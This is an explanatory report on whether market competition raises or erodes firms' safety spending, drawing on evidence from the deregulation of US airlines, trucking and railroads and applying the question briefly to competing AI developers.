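# Does competition among AI developers raise or erode safety investment? The evidence from transport deregulation

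## What transport deregulation changed and what it left in place

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition leads firms to spend more on safety or less. The same question now applies to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and the usual source of evidence is the deregulation of American transport. Between 1978 and 1980 the U.S. Congress passed three laws that ended most federal control over prices and entry in the airline, trucking and railroad industries. This was a rare case in which competition rose sharply, at known dates, in industries that count their accidents.

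Congress removed most economic regulation of transport, meaning government control of prices, routes and entry into the industry. It kept safety regulation, meaning government rules and inspections that set minimum standards. Because Congress removed one and kept the other, the transport evidence is limited in what it can show.

### Economic regulation before 1978

Congress first put commercial airlines under comprehensive federal regulation in 1938, and from 1940 the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) handled economic regulation. The board set fares, awarded routes and specified how often airlines flew between pairs of cities, according to Navasarkian (2022), in *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector and the 1978 Airline Deregulation*. It could be very slow, and Continental Airlines sued after eight years of obstacles to its request for a route between Denver and San Diego. Between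 1950 and 1974, the board rejected 79 applicants in a row that wanted to start an airline, according to *What Deregulation Has Meant for Airline Safety* (1986), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favored deregulation.

Under regulation, airlines could not compete on price, so they competed on service. *Transportation Deregulation and Safety* (Moses and Savage, 1988), a summary of a conference at Northwestern University, describes a common belief that regulated airlines replaced aircraft too early and flew more departures than their passenger numbers justified, and that the board then granted fare increases to cover the higher costs. Regulation reduced financial pressure on airlines but did not remove it, because fare increases followed the industry's average performance and an individual airline could still lose money.

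The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) was the equivalent regulator on land. It had regulated railroads since 1887, and a 1935 law gave it similar powers over trucking. It decided which companies could enter trucking, what services they could offer and what rates they could charge, according to the encyclopedia entry *Motor Carrier Act (1935)*. Truckers also agreed on rates through associations called rate bureaus, and the ICC's approval protected them from antitrust law.

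### What the three Acts removed

The *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* removed the Civil Aeronautics Board's powers in stages. An airline that wanted a route still had to show that it was fit, willing and able to fly it, but an opponent now had to prove that the service was inconsistent with "the public convenience and necessity". In each year from 1979 to 1981, an existing airline could also claim one new route between two cities, which the board had to grant within sixty days unless it found the airline unfit. Each of these airlines could protect one of its own routes a year from such claims. The board could no longer reject a fare as too low if it was no more than 50 percent below a standard industry level, unless the fare was predatory. From July 1979 it also had to accept most increases of up to 5 percent above that level. Its remaining control over domestic routes lapsed at the end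 of 1981 and over domestic fares at the start of 1983. The board closed at the end of 1984.

Trucking followed in July 1980, when the *Motor Carrier Act of 1980* required the ICC to license any fit trucker whose service would meet a public demand or need, unless objectors proved that the service was against the public interest. The commission could not refuse a license merely because an incumbent would lose business. It also had to scrap the rules that made trucks pass through set gateway points or take roundabout routes. A trucker could raise or lower a rate by about 10 percent a year without the ICC ruling on whether the new rate was reasonable. From 1984, rate bureaus could no longer vote on most rates that a single carrier charged for hauls over its own lines.

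Three months later, the *Staggers Rail Act of 1980* left railroads largely free to set their own rates. The main exception was traffic over which the ICC found that a railroad had "market dominance", where the rate still had to be reasonable.

Deregulation was more gradual in practice than the signing dates suggest. The CAB began allowing freer entry and more price competition in 1977, so a before-and-after comparison that divides the record at October 1978 counts some months of competition as regulated. In trucking, the ICC's chairman, Darius Gaskins, interpreted the 1980 Act as removing most of the industry from the commission's oversight, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

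Competition almost certainly rose. Moses and Savage calculate that the average price of flying a mile fell by 23 percent in real terms between 1977 and 1986, after rising by 17.7 percent over the previous nine years, although cheaper fuel explains part of the fall. The Heritage Foundation counted 41 airlines with scheduled passenger service in 1978 and 175 in 1986, but by late 1987 the industry had consolidated markedly, according to *Safe Skies for Tomorrow* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. In trucking, the number of general freight carriers rose from 18,045 in 1980 to 30,481 at the end of 1984, according to federal figures in the Heritage Foundation's *Time to Complete Trucking Deregulation*.

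### What the Acts left in place

Air safety was the job of a different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which wrote and enforced safety rules, certified pilots and ran air traffic control. *Aviation Safety* (1987), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, found that Congress had not changed the FAA's role in safety when it deregulated the airlines nine years earlier.

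The 1978 Act added safety duties. Congress named safety "the highest priority in air commerce" and declared that it intended deregulation to cause "no diminution" of the safety standard the country had reached. It required the Secretary of Transportation to report every January, starting in 1980, on how far the Act had affected air safety. Each report had to cover accidents, incidents and rule violations, the number of inspectors the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) needed, changes in how airlines operated, and whether the existing rules were still adequate. The first was the FAA's *Effect of the Airline Deregulation Act on the Level of Air Safety* (1980). Using 1978 as its baseline, the agency found no evidence that deregulation had raised accident rates in 1979, though a single year of data on rare events could hardly settle the question.

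Safety regulation also changed. Commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes, had long operated under lighter safety rules than large jet airlines. In the 1978 Act, Congress asked for commuter flights to be as close as feasible to the larger airlines' level of safety. The FAA had already rewritten its commuter rules to be substantially stricter in anticipation of deregulation. Its general aviation field offices spent about a quarter of their technical staff time on commuters and air taxis in fiscal 1978 and about half in fiscal 1979, so other safety programs received less attention. The total number of federal inspectors was falling over the same period. Any improvement in commuter safety after 1978 could therefore be partly due to stricter rules introduced at the same time as competition.

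Trucking had the same division. The Office of Technology Assessment describes how agencies within the Department of Transportation set minimum standards for vehicle equipment, driver qualifications and truck operations, while the ICC separately controlled the market. Congress kept those standards in 1980 and added an insurance requirement. Interstate for-hire truckers had to carry at least $750,000 of coverage, or $5 million if they hauled the most dangerous cargoes, though the Secretary of Transportation could set lower minimums for the first two years.

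The period after 1978 thus tested more competition under minimum safety rules. It cannot show how competition affects safety where no such rules exist.

### The critics' prediction and its opposite

Critics expected accidents to rise. John Nance, a former Braniff pilot whose 1986 book the Heritage Foundation tried to rebut, warned that $99 tickets might lead to passenger deaths. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1988), a report on how to measure the safety of individual airlines, described increasing concern that airlines were operating less safely under deregulation.

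Moses and Savage describe the critics' argument that competition cuts profit margins, that firms with thin margins spend less on training, maintenance and new equipment, and that the reduced spending causes accidents. Alexander's *Motor carrier deregulation and highway safety* reports the same concern about trucking, that firms cut safety spending to stay competitive and that accidents and deaths increased as a result. Each step in the argument needs its own evidence.

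| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investment | Money, staff, time or computing power that a firm uses to make harm less likely | An airline's spending on mechanics |
| Safety outcome | What actually happens, such as accidents, injuries or deaths, usually stated as a rate | Fatal accidents per 100,000 departures |
| Accident | In aviation, an event that involves death, serious injury or substantial damage | A jet crashes on landing and a passenger dies |
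| Incident | In aviation, a hazardous event that stops short of an accident | A jet bumps a baggage cart |
| Operating margin | Operating profit as a share of revenue, before interest and tax | A trucker with $100 of revenue and $96 of operating costs has a margin of 4 percent |
| Confounder | Something else that changed at the same time and could explain the result | Air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981 |

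Safety investment and safety outcomes can move in different directions. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, point out that the latest twin-engine jets needed much less maintenance than earlier models, so an airline could spend less on mechanics without flying less safely. They also warn against relying on accidents alone, because deregulation could have made flying less safe by causing more engine shutdowns and near-collisions without causing more crashes. The airline death rate had been falling since the earliest years of commercial aviation, as the economists McKenzie and Shughart observe, so a further fall after 1978 is weak evidence that deregulation did no harm.

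Early evidence points to a margin squeeze in trucking. Moses and Savage report that expenses at the 20 largest trucking firms rose from 94.0 to 96.4 percent of revenue between 1980 and 1985, so the average operating margin fell from 6.0 to 3.6 percent. Fuel prices dropped over those years and firms contained their labor costs, so the squeeze must have come from revenue. But the large firms were also losing freight to smaller, cheaper rivals, and figures for 20 incumbents do not show what happened to margins across the whole industry.

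Critics also described ways accidents could rise even if no established firm cut its safety budget. Tight schedules might push truck drivers to speed and skip rest, and airlines might press pilots to fly with faulty equipment. New entrants, the firms that began competing after deregulation, might bring inexperienced managers and old equipment that they would not maintain. Small communities might be served by small aircraft with less experienced pilots. Proof that the big airlines had kept up their maintenance would not rule out any of these possibilities.

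Supporters of deregulation predicted that safety would stay the same or improve. The head of the FAA told a House subcommittee in September 1977 that regulatory reform would not make flying less safe. The Heritage Foundation went further, arguing that competition protects passengers because customers stop flying with an airline they believe is dangerous. One of its examples was Air Florida, which never recovered from the publicity after one of its planes crashed into the Potomac River in 1982. The argument depends on passengers being able to tell safe airlines from unsafe ones. Moses and Savage doubt that they can, because crashes are rare and seem to happen to airlines at random.

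Congress made a separate argument for deregulating railroads. In the Staggers Act it found that railroads earned less than any other mode of transport, too little to pay for necessary capital improvements, and it projected a shortfall of $16 billion to $20 billion by 1985. The act made it federal policy to promote a safe and efficient rail system by allowing railroads to earn adequate revenues. In effect Congress agreed with the critics that firms short of money neglect safety, but it expected deregulation to raise railroads' earnings rather than lower them. If railroads became both richer and safer after 1980, that would count as a success for deregulation and also support the critics' claim that safety depends on earnings.

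### The same argument about AI

People now apply the critics' argument to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Many observers think these companies are in an AI race, a competition in which reaching a capability or a market first brings a large extra reward. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports critics' view that the money at stake will always outweigh the case for slowing down. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, and they faced pressure to justify those valuations by continually improving their models. Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and developers would have to outpace their competitors to profit from that investment. Mills also reports a reply from President Trump and others that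 companies could face civil or criminal liability if they fail to make their products safe, which resembles the argument about airlines and their reputations. Airlines were under pressure from falling fares, while AI developers are under pressure from investors' expectations and the prize for being first, but these pressures don't establish how much a developer spends on safety.

Several questions need answers before the transport record can be applied to that argument. Did airline accident rates change after 1978, and was deregulation responsible, or did something else change at the same time? Did airlines cut maintenance? Were struggling airlines and new entrants less safe than profitable, established ones? Do trucking and railroads show the same pattern? For AI, what do formal models and experiments predict about safety when developers race, and what do developers invest in safety in practice?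 Finally, do the transport findings depend on conditions that AI may lack, starting with a federal safety regulator that was already operating when the competition began?

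## How competition can raise or lower a firm's safety spending

In economic theory, competition can either raise or lower a firm's safety spending. It can leave a firm short of cash or push it toward bankruptcy, and either could lead the firm to cut safety spending. Competition can also make it easier for customers to leave after an accident, which gives the firm a reason to spend more.

### How much safety a firm buys

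A firm that cares only about money will still spend something on safety, because accidents are expensive. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* models an airline that faces two costs on every flight. One is prevention, which climbs more steeply the safer the airline already is. The other is the probability of a crash multiplied by the damage the airline would pay for, including the aircraft, compensation, higher insurance premiums and lost passengers. The airline minimizes its total cost by adding prevention until the last dollar spent saves one dollar of expected crash costs. It would never choose less safety than that, because doing so would raise its total cost and make it less attractive to passengers.

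An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a firm spends s million dollars on safety, and the probability of a serious accident is 0.10 × e^(−s/10). With no spending the probability is 10 percent, and each additional $10 million cuts it by about 63 percent. If an accident would cost the firm L million dollars, the firm chooses s to minimize:

s + 0.10 × e^(−s/10) × L

Spending another $1 million reduces the expected loss by about 0.01 × L × e^(−s/10) million. The firm gains from spending more until that saving falls to $1 million, which happens at s = 10 × ln(L/100), where ln is the natural logarithm. Its spending therefore depends only on L, the loss it would bear itself, and it spends nothing if that loss is below $100 million.

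Suppose an accident does $500 million of harm. A firm that would have to pay for all of it spends $16.1 million on safety. If bankruptcy caps the firm's loss at $200 million, it spends only $6.9 million. If the firm would have to pay for all the harm and would also lose $300 million because customers leave, it spends $20.8 million.

| Firm's situation | Loss it bears ($ million) | Safety spending ($ million) | Accident probability | Spending plus expected harm ($ million) |
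|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for all the harm | 500 | 16.1 | 2.0% | 26.1 |
| Pays for all the harm but can raise only $10 million | 500 | 10.0 | 3.7% | 28.4 |
| Bankruptcy caps its loss | 200 | 6.9 | 5.0% | 31.9 |
| Customers would also leave | 800 | 20.8 | 1.25% | 27.0 |

The last column counts $500 million of harm in every row, whoever pays for it. It excludes lost customers, on the assumption that rivals gain what the firm loses. The example also leaves out delay, which matters in an AI race because a developer that spends time on safety could lose the prize for being first.

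Real firms do not know exactly how much safety their spending produces. Savage describes accidents in complex systems as chains of events in which several defenses fail together, so an airline can remove one defense and see no effect for years. Nance, the former pilot whose warnings helped start the debate, argued that an airline's head of maintenance would struggle to resist budget cuts because nobody could say how much risk a particular cut added. Budget cuts could therefore make an airline less safe even if nobody intended it.

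### Scarce cash

The simplest reason for a firm to cut safety spending is that it cannot raise the money. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) includes limits on financing among the reasons an airline's finances might affect its safety. In the example, the firm that can raise only $10 million would like to spend more on safety, because each extra dollar would save it about $1.84 in expected losses.

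Airlines are also tempted to cut safety spending because they pay for prevention now, while crashes come later, at unpredictable times. Savage points out that even a very careless airline may go several years without a visibly worse record. A struggling airline might cut training or maintenance in the hope of surviving until business improves.

Competition reduces safety through this route only if it reduces profits, and Congress expected railroads to earn more after deregulation, not less.

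### Limited liability near bankruptcy

A firm close to bankruptcy may cut safety spending even when it has the cash. Bulow and Shoven (1978), in *Forced Bankruptcy*, modeled how conflicts among stockholders, bondholders and banks determine when a firm fails. Golbe (1981), in *The Effects of Imminent Bankruptcy on Stockholder Risk Preferences and Behavior*, used their conditions for bankruptcy to work out how much risk stockholders want the firm to take. Because the law limits stockholders' losses to what they invested but doesn't limit their gains, a gamble can raise their average return even if it leaves the firm's unchanged.

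Suppose a firm owes $100 million and owns assets worth $100 million, so its stockholders have nothing. The firm then takes a gamble that is equally likely to leave its assets worth $50 million or $150 million. Stockholders now receive either nothing or $50 million, an average of $25 million, and the lenders lose $50 million if the gamble fails.

Skipping maintenance can be a similar gamble, and it can lower the firm's expected costs even when it raises the combined cost to everyone. In the earlier example, the firm with a capped loss would face $20.1 million in spending and expected losses if it spent the full $16.1 million on safety. Spending only $6.9 million lowers its total to $16.9 million but raises the combined cost to everyone from $26.1 million to $31.9 million.

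*Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) gives two reasons why a failing airline might still protect its safety record. Bankruptcy can be expensive, so firms may avoid anything that makes it more likely. Failing airlines also tend to merge or find a buyer rather than sell off their assets, and a recent crash would lower what a buyer would pay. According to Moses and Savage, Golbe herself later argued that theory alone cannot determine whether higher profits make a firm safer or less safe. Rose later found empirically that lower profits were associated with more accidents, mainly at smaller airlines.

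This mechanism also requires real financial distress. Narrower margins at the largest trucking firms could have made cash scarcer, but the owners of a profitable firm still have a lot to lose.

### Insurers and employees

Insurers and employees could stop a firm from cutting safety even if its customers didn't notice. Rose argues that insurers have a strong incentive to monitor airlines and charge risky ones more, so cutting safety could raise an airline's total costs. Moses and Savage are more doubtful, because insurers usually base premiums on the whole industry's record. If so, an airline that cuts its maintenance keeps most of the savings and shares the higher premiums with its competitors.

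Pilots and flight attendants have even more reason to watch safety closely, since they fly constantly. They may resist cuts to safety spending or demand higher pay for the added risk. But Rose notes that this depends on the other jobs open to them. Employees who earn much more than they could elsewhere may accept some extra danger rather than leave.

### Reputation when customers cannot see safety

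Customers can discipline a firm by leaving if the firm loses something when they go. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) shows when this threat is strong enough to deter cheating. In its model, buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, and no court enforces the seller's promises. But if a firm cheats one customer, all customers find out and stop buying from it.

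Even then, firms cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of producing good quality. A firm that makes no profit on future sales loses nothing when its customers leave, and it can make a quick profit by selling poor quality at the price of good quality. Buyers anticipate this and pay only for the minimum quality they can check for themselves, so no firm supplies the better product, even though customers would have paid for it.

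Klein and Leffler's solution is a price far enough above cost to make honesty more profitable than cheating. If an honest firm earns an extra profit of H every year, those profits are worth H/r today, where r is the interest rate. Cheating brings a single year's profit of C, worth C/(1 + r) today. The firm stays honest as long as C/H is less than (1 + r)/r, which is 21 when the interest rate is 5 percent. A firm earning an extra $1 million a year would cheat only if it could make more than $21 million that way. If competition cut its extra profit to $100,000 a year, it would cheat for anything over $2.1 million.

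Klein and Leffler's model gives critics of deregulation a reason to worry about thin margins even at firms with plenty of cash. Honesty is harder to sustain in airlines than in the model, because passengers may not discover for years that an airline has cut its maintenance. Klein and Leffler note that firms need a larger price premium to stay honest when information spreads less well. But investments that a firm cannot resell, such as advertising that builds its name, also give it something to lose if it cuts quality.

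In one of the economist Carl Shapiro's models, a firm may supply higher quality than it otherwise would to improve its reputation. In another, customers assume that every new firm is bad, so a good one must charge low prices at first, then recover the loss through higher prices once customers have learned that it is good. Reputation could therefore make a new airline especially careful, if it has enough money to get through the early years.

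Savage considers a market in which passengers know exactly how safe each airline is. If a regulator set fares, two airlines on a route would both offer about the level of safety the typical passenger wanted. If the airlines set their own fares, one would become safer and more expensive and the other cheaper and less safe, because rivals that differ compete less on price. Deregulation would then raise safety at some airlines and lower it at others.

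Statistical studies usually cannot distinguish the safety records of similar airlines in the same region. Savage thinks that poor information explains much of this, since an airline gains little from extra safety that its passengers do not notice. In the extreme case, every airline would reduce safety to the level that minimizes its own costs. Savage doubts that this has happened and suggests that passengers can recognize a "notorious" airline even if they cannot rank the others.

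Fear of flying may also help. Fischhoff and colleagues studied attitudes to 30 common risks in 1978 and found that people dreaded commercial aviation most, much more than handguns or motorcycles. People who dread crashes this much should be willing to pay for a very safe industry, even if they cannot tell which airline is safest.

### Whether regulated airlines bought too much quality

A fall in safety spending after deregulation would not be a problem if airlines had been spending too much before it. Alfred Kahn, the economist who chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board as deregulation began, believed that regulation had led airlines to supply too much quality. Moses and Savage apply this idea to safety. If Kahn was right, an efficient airline might need fewer mechanics and smaller maintenance bases than a regulated one.

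The evidence for Kahn's view comes from features that passengers can easily see, such as the number of flights. It is less clear why airlines competing for passengers would oversupply safety, which passengers can't see. One possible reason is that airlines had less reason to economize on anything, including maintenance, because the board was willing to raise fares when costs rose.

The Cato Institute, which generally favored deregulation, accepted that if regulated airlines had kept safety standards above the federal minimum, fare competition could have forced them to lower those standards closer to the minimum. Whether passengers would be worse off depends on how much they valued the extra safety compared with what they saved on fares.

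### Separating the effects of competition from the effects of government

An airline does not determine its safety alone. Moses and Savage write the level of safety as:

S = f(E, B, C)

Here E stands for the firm's economic incentives, including what customers will pay for safety, what prevention costs, insurance and the amount of competition. B is safety oversight, meaning standards, inspections and penalties. C is infrastructure such as runways, airports and air traffic control. In all the cases described so far, competition affects safety spending by changing E.

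Oversight matters most when a firm would otherwise choose too little safety. Rose points out that market incentives alone determine an airline's safety investment only if federal standards are below the level it would choose anyway. In the worked example, a rule requiring at least $12 million of safety spending would not affect the firm that already spends $16.1 million, but it would make the firm near bankruptcy raise its spending from $6.9 million to that minimum, cutting its accident probability from 5 to about 3 percent. Whether the firm obeys the rule depends on the cost of complying, the chance that inspectors catch violations and the size of the penalty.

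Deregulation changed E. Moses and Savage argue that B and C should then have changed too, since more airlines need more inspectors and more flights need more airport and air traffic capacity. They split the change in safety into two parts:

- A type I change is the effect of the new incentives, assuming that the government adjusts oversight and infrastructure properly.
- A type II change is the further effect of the government's failure to adjust them.

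Suppose an industry had 10 accidents per million flights before deregulation. With the right number of inspectors and runways, it would have had 11 afterward, but it actually had 13. The type I change is the increase from 10 to 11, and the type II change is the increase from 11 to 13. Comparing accident rates before and after deregulation shows only the total increase of three.

Moses and Savage blame a type II fall in safety on the government rather than on deregulation, contending that oversight and infrastructure did not keep up with the industry after 1978. But whether a fall counts as type II depends on how much oversight is considered adequate. They treat cutting corners as a type II problem when better inspection would have prevented it, even if competition created the temptation. A critic of deregulation could reasonably reply that a policy should be judged by its effects under the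 inspectors a country actually has.

A type I fall need not make society worse off. Some passengers might prefer a much cheaper flight that is slightly less safe, and Moses and Savage argue that regulation before 1978 in effect denied them that choice. If a firm in the worked example cuts its safety spending from $20.8 million to $16.1 million, the accident probability rises from 1.25 to 2 percent, but spending plus expected harm falls from $27.0 million to $26.1 million. Moses and Savage also cite Morrison and Winston's estimate that competitive fares and schedules produced $16 billion of benefits, which would have to be weighed against any loss of safety.

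This argument has limits. Passengers can't choose a cheaper, riskier airline if they don't know which airlines are riskier. People living under a flight path get no discount for the added danger. Their risk is an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the firm and its customers. And passengers who wanted the old level of safety are worse off if no airline still offers it.

### What crashes cost aircraft manufacturers

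Reputation can increase safety spending only if firms lose future business because of accidents. Economists have tested this using bookings and share prices. If a company's shares fall by more than the market just after a crash, the extra fall is an estimate of the future profit investors expect it to lose. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reviews these studies, which cover only fatal accidents.

The most dramatic case was the crash of an American Airlines DC-10 in Chicago on May 25, 1979, which killed 273 people. McDonnell Douglas, which made the aircraft, lost about 10 percent of its stock market value, roughly $100 million, within four days. Its shares fell another 10 percent when the FAA withdrew the DC-10's certificate and grounded the fleet. These losses were much larger than the direct costs of the accident, which is consistent with investors expecting the company to sell fewer aircraft.

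Some of the loss disappeared as evidence began to point to improper maintenance. In a 1986 study, Andrew Chalk estimated that McDonnell Douglas shares were still down by 14 to 22 percent on various dates in July. Gordon Karels tried to reproduce those results and got estimates ranging from a 1 percent gain to a 21 percent loss, none of them statistically significant.

A second DC-10 crash, at Sioux City in July 1989, had almost no effect on the manufacturer's share price. Early reports suggested that the design of the hydraulic system was a major factor, yet McDonnell Douglas shares fell only 0.9 percent the next day, when the market fell 0.7 percent. The shares rose over the following week.

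Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, looked at a wider set of crashes in which the aircraft was a suspected cause. Manufacturers lost an average of $21.3 million in value, and Chalk concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not explain the whole loss. Rose is not convinced, because the sample had only 19 accidents and the 1979 crash may account for much of the average. Chalk's data show no statistically significant losses for Boeing or Lockheed.

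Passengers reacted less than investors did. Barnett and Lofaso compared DC-10 market shares on 18 routes in the six months before and after the 1979 crash and found no systematic change, but they had no data on fares. After the 1989 crash, Barnett, Menighetti and Prete studied travel agency bookings on 14 routes. In the first two weeks, about one in three passengers who would normally have chosen a DC-10 flight avoided it. Within eight weeks, bookings had returned to within 10 percent of their earlier level.

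Regulatory action may explain the 1979 losses better than reputation does. When the FAA grounded the DC-10, shares in American Airlines fell by 5.3 percent and shares in other airlines that flew it by 2.9 percent. The initial fall after the crash was about 2 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. Airlines without DC-10s were unaffected. The grounding cost airlines money directly and raised the possibility that McDonnell Douglas would have to redesign the aircraft, so the falls in share prices may mostly reflect B rather than E.

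In 2024 the Cato Institute described reports that a record number of travelers were changing their plans to avoid Boeing aircraft, while the company's share price had hit a five-month low. These reports also lack a comparison group, so they cannot show how much of the share price's fall came from passengers' choices.

### What crashes cost airlines

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) point out in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* that airlines can insure against most of the direct costs of a crash but not against losing passengers. They studied 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. In the 62 with passengers aboard, the airline's shares fell an average of 1.3 percent on the first trading day and 1.5 percent over two days. Rose puts the average loss at $12 million in 1990 dollars. Borenstein and Zimmerman found the falls statistically significant but quite small compared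 with the total cost of an accident to society.

Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney studied 56 airline accidents between 1964 and 1987, grouped by cause. After the 34 accidents attributed to pilot error, the airline's shares fell by about 1.6 percent in one day and 2.3 percent in two, a loss of $22 million to $31 million in 1990 dollars. After the other 22, where the airline was not at fault, shares fell about half as much, and the estimates were imprecise. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors punish only airlines that are to blame. Rose notes that the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

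Higher insurance premiums account for part of the loss. Mitchell and Maloney estimated that an airline at fault for a crash paid extra liability premiums over the next five years worth about 90 percent of its annual premium before the crash. Including insurance on the aircraft, the increases were worth about $10 million, or between a third and a half of the fall in share value. So insurers seem to charge individual airlines more after a crash, even if premiums mostly follow the industry's record. The rest of the fall in share value, roughly $12 million to $21 million, could reflect lost customers.

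Borenstein and Zimmerman also measured demand directly, by comparing each airline's traffic after an accident with the traffic expected without one. Accidents between 1960 and 1977 had virtually no effect on traffic. After the 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, airlines lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic over four months, mostly in the first two. Rose calculates an average revenue loss of more than $100 million in 1990 dollars.

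This change is the best evidence here that deregulation strengthened an airline's incentive to be safe, but it is weak evidence. We would expect such a change if competition made it easier for passengers to leave. However, the estimate is based on 13 accidents and is at best marginally significant. The revenue losses are also much larger than the falls in share value, and the airlines that lost more revenue did not lose more share value.

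It is also unclear where the missing passengers went. If they had switched airlines, competitors should have gained traffic, but Borenstein and Zimmerman found little sign that they did. After the eight largest accidents, demand for other airlines may have risen by about 1 percent for a month, and their share prices did not move. Taken literally, these figures mean that most passengers who avoided the airline that had the accident did not fly at all, which Rose finds hard to believe.

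Later evidence from Taiwan makes it more plausible that one airline's carelessness can also lose business for its competitors. Savage reports that Wong and Yeh, using data from 1981 to 1999, found that an airline's monthly traffic fell by about 22 percent after a crash, for two and a half months on average. Traffic on other airlines also fell temporarily, by about 5 percent, apparently because a crash can frighten people away from flying altogether.

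Even the larger estimates would not change safety spending much in the worked example. If a $500 million loss grows by $22–31 million, the firm's spending rises from $16.1 million to $16.5–16.7 million. If the loss grows by $100 million, spending rises to $17.9 million, still well below the $20.8 million that the firm would spend if it expected to lose $300 million from customers leaving.

Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large movements in airline shares after accidents but attributed them to investors who trade these shares for the short term. They concluded that the share-price losses do not directly motivate airlines to be safer.

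Rose points out that even a very safe airline will occasionally crash, so passengers may learn little about its standards from a single accident and may be right to keep flying with it. A weak reaction to a crash could mean that passengers do not notice or understand differences in safety. It could also mean that reputation works extremely well, because airlines expect severe punishment for cutting corners and so never do it. Researchers cannot distinguish these two possibilities by studying what happens after crashes.

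## Checking whether airline accident rates changed after 1978

Economists cannot settle from theory alone whether competition made flying more dangerous, so they have turned to the accident record. Flying became much safer between the 1950s and the 1990s, but economists dispute whether it improved as quickly after 1978 as before. The answer depends on what an analyst counts, what they divide the count by, and which earlier years they use as a baseline.

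### Accidents, fatal accidents or deaths

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates crashes, keeps the official count of airline accidents. Its accident rates exclude sabotage, terrorism and other deliberate acts, according to its *Statistical Reviews*.

Accident totals include very different kinds of events. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight because four bolts had been missing since the aircraft was delivered. Eight people had minor injuries, but the event counts as an accident because the aircraft was substantially damaged. It is not included in counts of fatal accidents or deaths, although according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* it endangered all 177 people aboard. Accident totals also include cases in which passengers were badly hurt in turbulence because they had not fastened their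 seatbelts. *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety* (Oster and Zorn, 1987) calls this a surprisingly common cause of serious injury.

The number of deaths matters most to passengers, but it varies widely from year to year because one crash can kill hundreds of people. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* list 1 death in 1980, 526 in 1985, 1 in 1993 and 239 in 1994. The number of fatal accidents varies less, but a crash that kills one person counts the same as one that kills everyone aboard.

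Near misses are far more common than accidents, but the number on record depends on how the government collects reports. McKenzie and Shughart, in *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety*, note that airlines reported an average of 1,620 a year from 1968 to 1971, when reporting a near miss protected them from punishment. That protection expired in 1972, and the number fell to 231. It had risen to 840 by 1986, but the FAA had introduced a new monitoring system in 1985.

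### Departures or miles

Analysts usually divide accidents by the number of departures, because most crashes happen during takeoff or landing. A 2,000-mile flight has one takeoff and one landing, just like a 200-mile flight, so it is not ten times as risky. Dividing by miles makes an airline with long flights look safer than one with short flights, even if their takeoffs and landings are equally dangerous.

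The gap in risk between commuter and large airlines depends heavily on whether it is measured per passenger-mile or per boarding. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, compares the two groups over 1992–96. The risk of death per passenger-mile was almost six times as high on commuter airlines, but the risk per passenger boarding was only 46 percent higher, because the average commuter trip was 240 miles and the average trip on a large airline was 990.

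Boardings are also a flawed measure because, as Oster and Zorn point out, a passenger on a flight with one stop counts as one boarding but goes through two takeoffs and two landings. Accidents per departure avoid this problem where the data exist.

### Comparing the years before and after

Most simple comparisons of accident rates before and after 1978 favor deregulation. Oster and Zorn compared 1970–78 with 1979–85 for several groups of airlines, including the "trunk" airlines, which grew out of the 16 that the government licensed in 1938. Rose cites a similar comparison by Barnett and Higgins, who found that risk fell but would have fallen further without the new entrants.

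| Measure | Source | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per billion passenger-miles | McKenzie and Shughart | 1.19 (1972–78) | 0.48 (1979–86) | −60% |
| Passenger's risk of death per domestic jet flight | Barnett and Higgins | 1 in 2.5 million (1971–78) | 1 in 7.4 million (1979–86) | −66% |
| Deaths per million boardings, trunk airlines | Oster and Zorn | 0.36 (1970–78) | 0.38 (1979–85) | +6% |
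| Fatal accidents per million departures, trunk airlines | Oster and Zorn | 0.38 (1970–78) | 0.22 (1979–85) | −42% |
| Serious-injury accidents per million departures, trunk airlines | Oster and Zorn | 2.42 (1970–78) | 0.86 (1979–85) | −64% |

The fall in serious-injury accidents was statistically significant. Fatal accidents fell by 42 percent, but there were too few of them to rule out chance.

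These comparisons also don't account for the downward trend before 1978. Savage calculates that deaths per passenger-mile on large airlines fell by an average of 7.4 percent a year in the 1970s. At that pace, the death rate would have fallen by about 44 percent between the midpoints of McKenzie and Shughart's two periods. It actually fell by 60 percent, but one or two large crashes could remove the difference.

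### Testing for a break in the trend

Nancy Rose and the economists Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler used regressions to test whether the trend changed after deregulation. A simple version is:

ln(R) = a + b × t + c × D

R is the accident rate in year t, and D is 0 before deregulation and 1 afterward. Taking the logarithm turns a constant percentage decline into a straight line with slope b. If b is −0.07, the rate falls by about 7 percent a year. The coefficient c shows whether the rate jumped up or down after deregulation. Replacing D with the number of years since deregulation tests for a change in slope instead. If the new variable's coefficient were +0.04, an annual decline of 7 percent would have slowed to about 3 percent.

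Rose tried both versions on accidents per million departures from 1955 to 1990, and neither deregulation coefficient was significantly different from zero. Kanafani and Keeler used deaths per passenger-mile and also found no break. Savage repeated both studies with data up to 1996 and reached the same conclusion.

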